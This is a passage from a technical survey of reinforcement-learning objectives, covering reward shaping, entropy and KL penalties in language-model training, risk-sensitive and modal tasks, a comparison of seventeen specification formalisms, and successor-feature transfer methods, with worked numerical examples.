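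The extra deaths under the straight-line potential occur because terminal states, including lava, must have a potential of 0. The potential rises from −1 at the start to 0 at the goal, so halfway there, stepping into lava earns a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earns about 0.12. Over a whole episode the bonuses add up to the same amount either way, so dying is never optimal, but an untrained agent responds to the immediate reward before it has learned what follows.

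In a task without lava and with a narrower view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, although every run without a bonus did. Because the potentials are negative, discounting gives the agent a small positive bonus at every step, even for standing still, which could explain these failures. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this by shifting the potential so that standing still was penalised, but 2 of 10 runs still failed. The cause remains unknown, and their experiments cover only two small grids and one learning algorithm.

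### Bonuses for exploring

A designer may also reward the agent for visiting unfamiliar states. Such a bonus usually depends on how often the agent has visited the state during training, so it isn't a Markov reward. In the chain, suppose the bonus for moving from s₁ to s₂ is 3 the first time and 3/√n the nth time. The first loop earns 1, the second earns 0.12, and the third loses 0.27. As the bonus shrinks, the rewards approach those of the original task. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* describes a method that deliberately shrinks an arbitrary shaping reward to zero by the end of training.

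An entropy bonus doesn't fade unless the designer reduces it. Entropy measures how random a policy is, and the bonus replaces the reward r(s, a) with

r(s, a) − α · log π(a | s)

π(a | s) is the probability of the chosen action, and α sets the size of the bonus. In the knocking example with rewards of 2 and −1, the best policy always knocks when there is no bonus, knocks 95% of the time when α = 1, and knocks 73% of the time when α = 3.

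This bonus cannot be a Markov reward, because the same action in the same state earns a different amount when the policy changes. It can also express tasks that Markov rewards cannot. If both actions have a reward of 0 and α is 1, always knocking and always waiting each earn 0 per step, while an even mixture earns log 2, about 0.69. The even mixture is then the only optimal policy, and no Markov reward can make it so. Subramani and colleagues therefore treat regularised reinforcement learning as a separate way to specify objectives, and prove that it can express a task that reward machines and temporal logic cannot.

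### Staying close to a reference policy

The most prominent regulariser today is a penalty that keeps a language model close to an earlier version of itself. Developers often train a model on a learned reward r(x, y), which scores answer y to prompt x. They subtract a multiple β of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the current policy π and a reference policy, usually the model before this stage of training:

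E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

*A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) explains that the penalty is meant to stop the model's language from drifting, preserve its existing abilities and keep it from exploiting errors in the reward during training.

The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the reference policy towards answers with high reward. Suppose the reference model gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and their rewards are 0 and 1. Maximising reward alone would mean always giving B. With β = 1, the best policy gives B 23% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it gives B 99.96% of the time. If B had a reference probability of one in a million, even β = 0.1 would raise it only to 2%.

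*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that developers usually apply the reward at the end of the answer and spread the penalty over its tokens, the pieces of text that the model produces one at a time. The penalty at each token is β times the token's log-probability under the current model minus its log-probability under the reference model. If the current model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference gives it 0.25, the penalty is β × (ln 0.5 − ln 0.25), or about 0.69β. If training later lowers the current model's probability to 0.25, the penalty is zero.

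A designer also can't turn the penalty into an ordinary reward by fixing it at its values under the best policy. Under that policy, r minus the penalty is the same for every answer, so the resulting reward makes all answers equally good. The penalty works only if it changes with the policy, much as a multiplier fixed at its correct value couldn't enforce a constraint.

### When the code optimises something else

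Developers estimate the divergence from sampled answers, and Shah and colleagues show that a correct estimate can still train the model on the wrong objective. One estimator averages log(π/π_ref). If developers subtract it from the reward, the training updates follow the intended objective on average. If they instead add it to the loss, which training minimises directly, and the model learns from its own fresh answers, the penalty has zero average effect on the updates and adds only noise. Several such runs became unstable.

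GRPO, a popular algorithm that compares several answers to the same question, puts a different estimator in the loss, but it also misses the stated objective. For a one-token answer, its average update follows KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that this version amounts to pursuing reward while imitating the reference. In the example with β = 0.1, the best policy under this version gives B 91% of the time, compared with 99.96% under the stated objective. The implementation can therefore change what task a model learns, even when the written formula stays the same.

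### How recent methods use the penalty

Several recent methods weaken the penalty or drop it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) corrects GRPO's estimator but varies the size of the penalty by domain, and finds that a weak penalty or none can work better in mathematics. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) lists four earlier works that report better performance without it. Removing the penalty often has little effect. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 53.4% with the penalty and 54.0% without it for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) finds no noticeable effect on training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) drops the penalty because two copies of the model didn't fit in memory.

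These results mostly come from tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The reward then has fewer errors to exploit, and the tests measure little besides the trained skill. *APO* (2025) also ran general benchmarks on models that handle images and text. Without the penalty, these models did better on reasoning tasks but worse on the general benchmarks. The penalty was protecting abilities that the reward didn't measure, so testing only the trained skill would miss the harm from dropping it.

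Other methods update the reference during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, because otherwise the penalty comes to dominate training. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also updates its reference. In the example with β = 1, suppose training reaches the best policy before each replacement. B's probability is then 23% after one round, 69% after three and 99.96% after ten. With enough replacements, the model ends up with the policy that reward alone would have produced, so the penalty limits how fast the policy changes but no longer alters the task.

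A penalty of this kind can still be essential for learning. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch with a penalty for moving away from the policy that produced the latest data. When the reward came only at the end, removing the penalty made GRPO's errors increase during training.

### Side predictions

An agent can also learn to predict or control things that don't matter to its main task. White's taxi, for example, might predict whether it will hit a wall. To do this well, its neural network has to represent where the walls are, which also helps in finding a route. These side tasks are general value functions, so they fit White's format as it is.

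Max Jaderberg and colleagues introduced a well-known example, pixel control, in 2016 with an agent called UNREAL, which played video games and explored three-dimensional mazes. They divided the screen into a grid and had the agent learn, for each cell, how to change its pixels as much as possible. The agent still acted to maximise its main reward, and the side tasks affected it only through the part of the network they shared with the main task. It learned faster than a similar agent without the side tasks.

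In White's format, each cell is a task in which 𝒫 contains many policies, the reward is the amount of change in the cell, and the discount is a constant such as 0.9. The main task has its own tuple in the same environment, and the side tasks do not alter that tuple.

The side tasks can still affect the result if the network is too small for all of them. Suppose a learner can store only one number for the whole chain, where the true values average −2. If an equally weighted side prediction, whose correct answer is always 0, must share that number, the best compromise is −1. With a second number, the learner can fit each task as well as if it were the only one, so the effect disappears, just as the effect of White's interest function does.

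### What makes an objective auxiliary

Signals with the same formula can play different roles. If a designer adds the pixel-control signal to the main reward, the agent may make the screen flicker instead of doing its actual task. The same signal is harmless when the agent only learns about it as a separate auxiliary task. Similarly, a divergence penalty changes the best policy if the reference is fixed, but may merely slow training if the reference keeps moving.

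One can calculate how a signal affects the ranking of policies from the environment and the way the signal enters training. But whether the signal is auxiliary depends on the designer's intention. A developer who trusts a program that checks answers may regard the penalty as a training aid. Another may use the same penalty to keep the model writing fluently, in which case it expresses part of the task that the reward leaves out.

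Under Bahrpeyma's definition of shaping, the agent trains on the modified reward but the designer evaluates it on the original one. This suggests that an objective is auxiliary if the designer would ignore it when judging the finished agent. White's format has no place to record which objectives are auxiliary. Once someone has added a bonus to r, nobody can recover the original reward from the sum, so a designer who wants to keep the distinction has to store the two separately.

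## Risk, coverage, and how seventeen formalisms compare

A designer can keep the original reward separate from every bonus only if a suitable reward exists. For three kinds of task, often none exists, because the designer cares about something that an average over trajectories leaves out: how much the results vary, how the agent spreads its time, or what the agent could have done but didn't. Other formalisms can state some of these tasks. Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms and argue that none is both highly expressive and easy to optimise.

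### Risk

In an example from Skalse and Abate, one policy always earns 5, while another earns 11 or 0 with equal probability. A cautious designer might prefer the first policy, even though the second earns 5.5 on average. Economists describe such caution with a concave utility function, under which each additional unit of reward adds less utility than the one before. If utility is the square root of the total reward, the first policy has a utility of 2.24, and the second has an expected utility of half of 3.32, or 1.66.

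A Markov reward can express this preference if the agent makes only one such choice and earns nothing else. The designer replaces the rewards of 5 and 11 with their square roots, 2.24 and 3.32. This fails when rewards add up. Two rewards of 5 make 10, which has a square root of 3.16, but two rewards of 2.24 make 4.47. The right choice also depends on what the agent has already earned. If it has earned 100, the sure 5 gives a utility of 10.25 and the gamble an average of 10.27, so it should take the gamble that an agent with nothing should refuse. If the two agents face the choice in the same state, no Markov reward gives both of them the right incentive.

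Skalse and Abate prove a general version of this. Suppose two Markov rewards have the same discount, which is at least 0.5, and rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order. Then the return under one equals the return under the other times a positive constant, plus another constant. This rescaling doesn't change the agent's attitude to risk, so no second reward can make it more cautious while keeping the order of outcomes. The theorem rules out the standard risk-averse utility functions (exponential, quadratic, and power functions such as the square root).

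Skalse and Abate leave open whether the discount has to be at least 0.5. The theorem fails for some low discounts. Suppose one state has three actions, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the discount is 0.1. Later differences between two trajectories can add up to at most about 0.22, so the first step at which they differ determines which is better. Raising the highest reward from 2 to 3 leaves this order unchanged, but the change isn't a rescaling. The failure matters little in practice, because the discount is typically 0.9 or more.

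The theorem also covers trajectories that are impossible in a given environment. If the environment branches like a tree, the agent can reach each state in only one way. The state then determines the total reward so far, so the designer can transform the return freely. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting reward would produce different behaviour in other environments.

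White's format avoids the theorem in one case, because the theorem assumes a constant discount. Let G be an undiscounted total, and let its utility be 1 − e^(−αG), where a larger α means more caution. If the first reward is r and the later ones add up to G′, then

1 − e^(−α(r + G′)) = (1 − e^(−αr)) + e^(−αr) · (1 − e^(−αG′))

Exponential utility can be expressed with a reward of 1 − e^(−αr) and a discount of e^(−αr). At α = 0.1, the sure 5 is worth 0.39 and the gamble 0.33, so the agent prefers the sure 5. The method works because, under exponential utility, earlier earnings don't affect which gambles are worth taking. The original rewards r can't be negative, because a negative r would require a discount above 1.

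### Penalising variance

Bowling and colleagues consider an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. The agent first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the penalty is four times the variance. Always choosing 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, for a mean of 1.5, a variance of 0.25 and a score of 0.5. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a total of 1, for a variance of 0 and a score of 1.

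The best policy therefore has to remember the first reward. Every Markov reward has an optimal policy that needs no memory, so if the state omits the first reward, no Markov reward can make this policy the only optimal one. Bowling and colleagues attribute the failure to their fifth axiom and fix it by adding the first reward to the state.

This makes the right policy optimal, but it doesn't reproduce the whole ranking. Suppose the agent always chooses 1 after a 0, and chooses 1 after a 1 with probability q. Its score is 1 at q = 0, falls to 0.44 at q = 0.75 and rises to 0.5 at q = 1. A Markov reward on the enlarged states can't reproduce this fall and rise, because the expected return would change at a constant rate with q.

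The penalty also violates independence, one of the classical axioms. A sure total of 2 scores higher than a sure total of 1. But if each total instead has an even chance of being replaced by 0, the scores are −3 and −0.5, so the order reverses. Adding memory doesn't solve this. Expected utility is easier to handle, because a designer can record the running total in the state and reward each increase in the total's square root. The undiscounted sum of these rewards reproduces the whole ranking.

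### Coverage

Suppose a robot spends each step in one of two rooms and should divide its time equally between them. Expected reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so if an even split is optimal, staying in either room forever is optimal too. Convex reinforcement learning instead lets the designer minimise a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the occupancy measure. If x is the share of discounted time in the left room, one such function is (x − ½)², which is smallest at an even split.

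Zahavy and colleagues reply that reward is still enough for such tasks if it can change from round to round. In a simple version, the algorithm averages the robot's time shares over all rounds so far, then rewards whatever would reduce the function fastest from that average. Here, the reward is 1 − 2x for each step in the left room and 0 for each step in the right room.

If the robot spends the first round in the left room, the average x is 1 and the left room's reward becomes −1, so the robot spends the second round in the right room. The average is now ½ and both rooms have a reward of 0. If the robot then goes left again, the average rises to 0.67 and the left room's reward becomes −0.33, so the robot goes back to the right. After one, three, five and seven rounds, the averages are 1, 0.67, 0.60 and 0.57.

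Each round is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, but the robot never divides its time within a round. If the designer saved all these policies and ran one at random, the robot would stay in one room for the whole run. The designer instead has to convert the average counts into a single policy, which here tosses a coin at every step. The rewards also depend on what the robot did in earlier rounds, so they don't define the task by themselves. The designer defines the task by writing (x − ½)², and the rewards are a way of solving it. Zahavy and colleagues' result therefore supports reward as a learning signal more than as a way to specify tasks.

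The bowl shape matters because every small improvement then leads towards the best solution. The designer might instead want the robot to settle in one room, with a slight preference for the right-hand one. A robot that started mostly in the left-hand room could then improve its score by staying there, and would never find the better option.

### What the agent could have done

A modal task concerns what is possible rather than what happens. Skalse and Abate give the example "You should always be *able* to return to the start state," which requires the agent to keep a way back open but not to take it.

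Suppose a robot drops through a hatch to reach a goal in the cellar. One building has stairs out of the cellar and another doesn't. If the robot stays at the goal, its trajectory is the same in both buildings, but the instruction allows the drop only in the building with stairs. A Markov reward, a reward machine or an LTL formula depends only on the trajectory, so it can't distinguish the two cases. Skalse and Abate point out that computation tree logic, a relative of LTL that describes branching futures, can express many statements about what is possible.

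They define a modal reward R(s, a, τ), which also depends on the environment's transition probabilities τ. For example, it could be 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering a state from which the agent can't get back to the start. They prove that in any single environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward, but that no single ordinary reward does so in every environment unless the dependence on τ makes no real difference.

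For one building, the designer can list every state the agent can't return from and penalise entering it. Skalse and Abate argue that this defeats much of the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to specify tasks that an agent can pursue in unknown environments. The designer could also include a map of the building in the state so that an ordinary reward could depend on it, but the map would have to be correct.

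Modal tasks can make behaviour more robust. If a simulator underestimates how often a robot slips, one trained only to avoid falling may walk close to an edge, while one trained to avoid places where it could easily fall would keep its distance. Skalse and Abate also connect modal tasks to research on avoiding side effects, which also tries to limit the damage from a badly specified reward.

### How the comparison works

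Subramani and colleagues compare 17 formalisms by which rankings of stationary policies each can express. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can express every ranking that the other can. For all 289 ordered pairs, including each formalism paired with itself, they determine whether the first can express the second.

Six of the formalisms are the most useful to compare:

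- Markov rewards, with a constant discount below 1.
- Limit-average rewards, which score a policy by its average reward per step over unlimited time.
- LTL, which scores a policy by the probability that a formula is true.
- Reward machines, also with a constant discount below 1.
- Regularised objectives, which adjust each reward by some function of the policy's action probabilities in the current state.
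- Nonlinear functions of expected return, such as its absolute value.

The other 11 formalisms include functions of several returns, functions that assign a number to each trajectory or occupancy measure, and an explicit ranking of all policies. The table shows rankings that separate the six.

| Ranking of policies | Can state it | Cannot state it |
|---|---|---|
| Never leaving a room is best, and all policies that might leave tie | LTL, limit-average rewards | Markov rewards, reward machines |
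| Three deterministic policies rank in strict order, in an environment without chance | Markov rewards, limit-average rewards | LTL |
| One of two routes to the same final state is better | Markov rewards, LTL | Limit-average rewards |
| Opposite actions in two states are better than the same action in both | Reward machines, LTL, functions of return | Markov rewards, regularised objectives |
| Two actions are equally good, but choosing between them at random is worse | Regularised objectives | Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards |
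| Choosing an action with any probability of at least ½ is equally good, and anything less is worse | Functions of return | Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards |
| All policies that sometimes use each of three actions tie, and rank above the rest | LTL | Functions of return |

### Why the rankings differ

For the first ranking, suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in the room and can't return once it leaves. At a discount of 0.99, staying forever gives a return of 100, and a one-in-a-million chance of leaving at each step reduces this only to 99.99. Discounted returns always change gradually as the policy changes, so they can't rank one policy above a group of tied policies that come arbitrarily close to it. The average reward and the formula "never leave" can, because any constant chance of leaving makes the agent certain to leave eventually, and the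 score drops from 1 to 0.

LTL fails to rank three deterministic policies when no chance is involved, because each policy produces a single trajectory. A formula is either true or false of that trajectory, so at least two policies must tie. Limit-average rewards can't distinguish two routes to the same final state because a finite number of steps doesn't affect an average over infinite time.

A regulariser cannot express the task of taking opposite actions in two states, for the same reason that a Markov reward cannot. It adds a separate term in each state, and the terms for the two acceptable policies have the same sum as those for the other two. A function of the return can express the task. Suppose the agent starts in either state with equal probability and the discount is 0.9. In the left state, action 1 has a reward of −1 and action 2 has a reward of 1. In the right state, these rewards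 are swapped. The two acceptable policies then have expected returns of −10 and 10, and the other two have expected returns of 0. The absolute value of the expected return therefore ranks the acceptable policies equally, above the other two.

To see why mixtures and thresholds cause trouble, suppose a single choice between two actions determines the whole trajectory. Markov rewards, reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards all give each trajectory a value and then take the average, so a random choice scores somewhere between the two actions. It can't score below both, as it does under a regulariser that penalises randomness. If one action is better, a random choice also can't tie with it, though it can under a function that is 1 for expected returns of at least ½ and 0 otherwise.

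The last ranking uses one state with three actions. The formula "eventually the first action, eventually the second and eventually the third" is true with probability 1 if the policy sometimes takes each action, and with probability 0 otherwise. A function of the expected return gives the same value to any two policies with the same expected return. If the actions have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, a policy that takes all three equally often earns an average of 1 per step, but so does one that chooses between the first and the last with equal probability and never takes the second. Subramani and colleagues show that the same problem arises for any three rewards.

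They conclude that, apart from Markov rewards, each of these formalisms can express a task that the others can't. Their proofs compare the formalisms in pairs, often using a different ranking for each pair. For example, they use the room to separate LTL from reward machines, but the two routes to separate LTL from limit-average rewards. These proofs show that none of the five can replace another, but they don't by themselves show that each can express some task that none of the other four can.

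### Arbitrary functions

Some of the most expressive formalisms rank so high because they allow functions that no one would use in practice. Subramani and colleagues prove that applying an arbitrary function to each trajectory's return, before averaging, is as expressive as assigning any number to any trajectory. Their proof uses rewards that give every trajectory a different return. For example, suppose knocking has a reward of 1, waiting has a reward of 0 and the discount is 0.1. The sequence knock, wait, knock, knock has a return of 1.011, so the digits record the agent's actions and the function can assign any value to that record. An ordinary computer number stores about 16 digits, so a real program could not record actions this way beyond about 16 steps.

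They also prove that functions of several expected returns are as expressive as functions of the occupancy measure, but this can take a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state. With 100 states and 4 actions, that is 40,000 reward functions.

A function applied after averaging adds nothing to Markov rewards if it always rises with the expected return, because it then ranks policies exactly as the return does. All the extra expressivity comes from functions that are flat or decrease somewhere, such as the threshold and the absolute value. Subramani and colleagues suggest repeating the comparison with limits on numerical precision, the shape of the functions and the number of rewards. These limits could change the results considerably.

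Even a function that can assign any real number to each policy can't express every ranking of policies. It can't, for example, express every lexicographic ranking, which compares policies by one return and uses a second to break ties. Each value of the first return would need its own interval of scores, but there can be uncountably many such values, and the real line contains only countably many non-overlapping intervals. An explicit ranking can express any ordering, but writing one down is generally infeasible because even a single state with two actions has infinitely many stochastic policies.

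### Expressivity against ease of optimisation

Subramani and colleagues argue, but don't prove, that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and easy to optimise with current techniques. They suspect the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general, and leave studying the trade-off to future work. Their suspicion seems well founded, since even LTL lacks the learning guarantees that discounted rewards have.

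Minimising a convex function of the occupancy measure is one useful option between the extremes. If the environment is known, the possible occupancy measures satisfy linear constraints, so finding the best one is a convex optimisation problem that standard methods solve efficiently. This approach can express Markov rewards, coverage, entropy bonuses and limits on expected cost. It can't express the task of taking opposite actions in two states unless the designer adds memory.

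Skalse and Abate suggest a related method for any smooth function of several expected returns: improve the policy by following the function's gradient. Each update trains the policy on a weighted sum of the rewards, whose weights change with the returns. As with the two rooms, the method can get stuck if the function has the wrong shape. Skalse and Abate also cite existing algorithms for lexicographic, constrained, risk-sensitive and some modal tasks. An agent can therefore learn many tasks that no Markov reward expresses, but each may need its own algorithm.

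### Stationary policies and constant discounts

Ranking only stationary policies puts reward machines at a disadvantage, because designers use reward machines mainly for tasks that require memory. In the coffee task, for example, no deterministic stationary policy completes the errand, so the comparison covers only how the reward machine ranks policies that do the errand badly or not at all.

Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that allowing memory would change their results. Rankings of occupancy measures are near the top of their order, above reward machines, but only for stationary policies. The two knocking agents, one tossing a coin at every step and the other only once, have the same occupancy measure, so these rankings can't distinguish them. But a reward machine that gives 1 whenever the agent repeats its previous action gives them expected returns of 4.5 and 9 at a discount of 0.9.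 Whenever one formalism fails to express another for stationary policies, it also fails when policies can have memory, but some results showing that one formalism can express another don't carry over. Subramani and colleagues' table for policies with memory is incomplete.

The comparison also assumes a constant discount, so it doesn't rank White's format, but some of the examples show roughly where it belongs. White's format includes all Markov rewards with a constant discount, and its undiscounted encoding for avoidance can express the ranking about never leaving a room. It can't express the ranking about opposite actions in two states. It is therefore more expressive than ordinary Markov rewards, but neither it nor reward machines can express everything the other can. White's format also can't rank a random choice below both of the actions it mixes, because its return is a number assigned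 to each trajectory.

### Is a complete ranking the right standard?

Requiring a complete ranking makes the comparison sensitive to small differences, some of which a designer may not care about. Markov rewards fail on the room example because they rank a policy that rarely leaves above one that often leaves, whereas the target ranking treats them as equal. Many designers would prefer the Markov ranking, but the comparison counts it as a failure, just as it would if the reward ranked the worst policy first. As future work, Skalse and Abate mention measuring how much an agent could lose by training on the closest Markov reward, which would be more informative.

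Subramani and colleagues also ask whether the most expressive formalisms are worth having. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, and the designer judges policies by the probability distributions over trajectories they produce, any ranking that can't be produced by giving each trajectory a value and averaging must violate continuity or independence. The rankings in the table that penalise random choices or set a threshold probability each violate at least one of these axioms. Someone who accepts both axioms has no use for such rankings, but a company with a legal limit on its average emissions might.

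Different standards also explain some apparent contradictions. Subramani and colleagues prove that limit-average rewards can't express LTL, whereas the translation in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* succeeds because it adds memory and preserves only which policies are optimal. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* calls reward machines less expressive than LTL because they can't express specifications over infinite sequences. Subramani and colleagues find that each can express objectives the other can't, because they also consider policy rankings that depend on the size of numerical rewards.

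*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) adds memory to reward machines so they can express more than a finite set of states allows. It also lets the agent observe the state of the program that monitors its progress, which speeds up learning. Like the pushdown and numeric reward machines it cites, it computes rewards from the trajectory and averages the total, so it can't express the rankings about random choices and threshold probabilities.

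Subramani and colleagues' definition also lets the designer write a new specification for each environment, so a Markov reward counts as able to express the instruction to keep a way back open, since a suitable reward exists for each building. The LTL formula "never enter the stairwell" has the same meaning in any building with a label for the stairwell, while a reward function that lists individual transitions needs rewriting whenever the floor plan changes. The comparison does not count this advantage of LTL.

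## What a shared format buys for generalisation and transfer

A formula that means the same thing in every building is more useful if an agent can follow it without learning from scratch each time. White's separation of task and environment suggests a way to do this. A transition contains only a state, an action and a next state, so a designer can calculate the reward and discount afterwards for any task. If a robot passes the conference room on its way to the kitchen, the designer can use the same log to train it to reach either room. The designer can also give the agent the task as an input, alongside the state, and then ask it to do a task that wasn't in its training.

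Reusing experience across tasks requires an unchanged environment and an off-policy algorithm, which can learn about one policy from data produced by another. White considers the separation of task from environment particularly useful here. To act well on a new task, the agent must also have learned how its behaviour should change with the task. If the designer numbers the training tasks from 1 to 50, the agent has a task input but cannot work out from the number 51 what a new task requires.

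### Goals as inputs

The simplest task input is a goal. A goal-conditioned value function V(s, g) estimates the value of state s when the goal is g. In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues proposed training a single network on both inputs so that it could estimate values for goals it had not seen. The designer fixes the environment, the set of possible goals and the rule for success, and only the goal changes. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf et al., 2026) describes this as a practical case of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent handles new tasks with almost no further computation. The goal-conditioned approach covers only rewards that are 1 when a condition holds and 0 otherwise.

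Goals also let an agent learn from failed attempts. In 2017, Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay, which stores an attempt a second time under a goal that the agent did reach. Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares and should go to the right end, but it walks two steps to the left end and gets no reward. With the left end as the goal, its last step has a reward of 1 and a discount of 0, so at γ = 0.9 the middle square has a value of 0.9. The agent can calculate the new rewards because it has a rule for checking whether a state matches a goal.

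Relabelling can make an unlikely goal look easier than it is. Suppose an action leads to the kitchen with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the stairwell. The agent tries it 100 times with the kitchen as the goal and 100 times with the stairwell as the goal, and reaches the kitchen 10 times in each batch. The first batch gives 10 successes and 90 failures for the kitchen. If the agent relabels only its failures with the place it reached, the second batch adds 10 successes for the kitchen and no failures, so the apparent success rate is 20 out of 110, or 18%. Relabelling all 200 attempts with both goals gives the correct 10%.

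### Rewards as weights on features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, cover a wider class of tasks by writing the reward as a weighted sum of features:

r(s, a, s′) = w₁φ₁(s, a, s′) + … + w_dφ_d(s, a, s′)

The features φ might count deliveries of coffee and mail. The designer fixes them in advance, along with the environment and a constant discount, and each choice of weights w is then a task. For every policy π that it stores, the agent learns the policy's successor features ψ(s, a), which are the expected discounted totals of the features after taking action a in state s and following π from then on. Because expected return is linear, the policy's value on any of these tasks is

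Q(s, a) = w₁ψ₁(s, a) + … + w_dψ_d(s, a)

Suppose one stored policy delivers coffee and mail in expected amounts of 0.9 and 0.1, and another delivers 0.2 and 0.8. A new task gives coffee a weight of 1 and mail a weight of 2. Without taking any steps on the new task, the agent can calculate that the first policy scores 0.9 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.1 and the second scores 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 1.8.

The agent can also do better than picking the second policy. In generalised policy improvement, the agent looks up the value of each action under every stored policy at each step and takes the action with the highest value. If it has just delivered the mail, for example, it would deliver an average of only 0.1 more coffees under the second policy but 0.8 under the first, so it switches to the first.

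Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy, apart from a loss of at most 2ε/(1 − γ) when the stored values are wrong by at most ε. At γ = 0.99, errors of 0.01 allow a loss of 2, which is more than the value of either policy in the example, so the guarantee is weak unless the stored values are very accurate. The guarantee also compares the resulting policy only with the stored ones, so the agent may never find a third route that would deliver 0.7 of each, for a score of 2.1.

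Barreto and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of navigation tasks and a simulated robotic arm, and reported that it did significantly better than the alternatives. These results are now mainly of historical interest, but later methods still use the same value formula.

### A task that no weights express

Suppose the designer wants the robot to get 1 at the end of a trip if it delivered both coffee and mail, and 0 otherwise. Delivering only coffee must earn 0, so the weight for coffee is 0. The weight for mail is 0 for the same reason, so delivering both also earns 0 instead of 1.

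A more complicated formula for combining the expected amounts wouldn't help. A robot that delivers both items half the time and nothing otherwise has an expected amount of 0.5 for each item. So does a robot that always delivers one item, chosen by coin toss. But the first robot completes the task half the time, and the second never does.

The designer can add a third feature for delivering both, provided the state records what the robot has already delivered. Barreto and colleagues note that a weighted sum of features can represent any reward, since one of the features can be the reward itself. But the designer must then know the reward before the agent learns its successor features, and the method is meant to handle rewards that arrive later.

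*Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) extends the performance guarantees to tasks that the features can't express exactly, but these guarantees still allow serious errors. A common way to find the weights, described in *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), is to fit the new reward to the features by linear regression. If all four outcomes are equally common in the data, coffee and mail each get a weight of 1/3. Under these weights, a robot that always delivers only coffee scores 0.33, while one that delivers both 40% of the time and nothing otherwise scores 0.27, even though the designer wants both delivered and only the second robot ever does that.

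### Learning the features as well

Forward-backward representations, which Ahmed Touati and Yann Ollivier introduced in 2021, don't need features from a designer. They start from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to s′ after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. If the reward depends only on the state, the policy's value is the sum of M(s, a, s′) · r(s′) over all s′. In an environment with 1,000 states and 4 actions, M has 4 million entries for each policy, so the method learns a compressed version:

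M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) · ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of s′ in the training data. F and B are neural networks that each output a list of d numbers, and F · B is the dot product of the two lists. The input z, also a list of d numbers, represents both a task and the policy for that task. During training, the algorithm draws random values of z and adjusts the networks until the visits predicted from one state match the next state plus the discounted visits predicted from there. This requires no rewards and, as *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, no separate objective for learning the features.

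When a designer later supplies a reward, the agent averages r(s)B(s) over a sample of states to get z, then always takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. Touati and Ollivier proved, and Bagatella and colleagues restate, that this policy is optimal for any bounded reward if the factorisation is exact and each policy is optimal for its own z. An exact factorisation may need B(s) to contain as many numbers as there are states. With fewer, B(s) may be the same for two rooms, and then a reward for being in one room produces the same z as a reward for being in the other.

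The designer still fixes the environment and a constant discount before training. White's format makes the discount part of the task, but these models don't take it as an input. A designer can therefore ask the robot to spend time at its charger, but can't ask for the return to end when the robot arrives or first collides with something.

### One model for a humanoid robot

*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines a behavioural foundation model as an agent that trains without rewards in one fixed environment and can then immediately produce approximately optimal policies for a broad family of rewards. In *BFM-Zero*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) built such a model for a humanoid robot with 29 joints, using a simulator and 40 recordings of human motion, each several minutes long. The robot accepts rewards, poses and movements as instructions, and converts each to a z. For a reward, z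 is computed from the average above; for a pose s, from B(s); and for a movement, from the sum of B over its next few poses.

The table shows their simulated tests. Lower is better for errors, and higher is better for returns, which they measured over 500 steps.

| Model and test | Error in following a movement | Error in reaching a pose | Return on reward tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idealised model with full information and fixed physics | 1.07 | 1.03 | 299 |
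| Deployable model with varied physics | 1.10 | 1.14 | 222 |
| Deployable model in a different simulator | 1.08 | 1.10 | 207 |
| The same, with movements and poses from another collection | 1.03 | 1.47 | not applicable |

The model performed well on 175 unfamiliar movements, but its error on ten unfamiliar poses was a third higher than on the original ones. Li and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of poses directly, because the new ones may be harder. Making the model deployable reduced its performance most on reward tasks, where the return fell by about a quarter. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to rewards that are zero in most states, which means that even a small mistake can reduce the reward to zero.

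In qualitative tests on selected tasks, the same model then controlled a real robot, which danced, sat down, walked at set speeds and got up after people pulled it over. When Li and colleagues attached a 4 kg weight to the torso and asked for a one-legged stance, the robot hit something within 5 seconds. After a search for a better z, it balanced for more than 15 seconds with the same network. The search needed further interaction with the simulator, so the improved result was not zero-shot.

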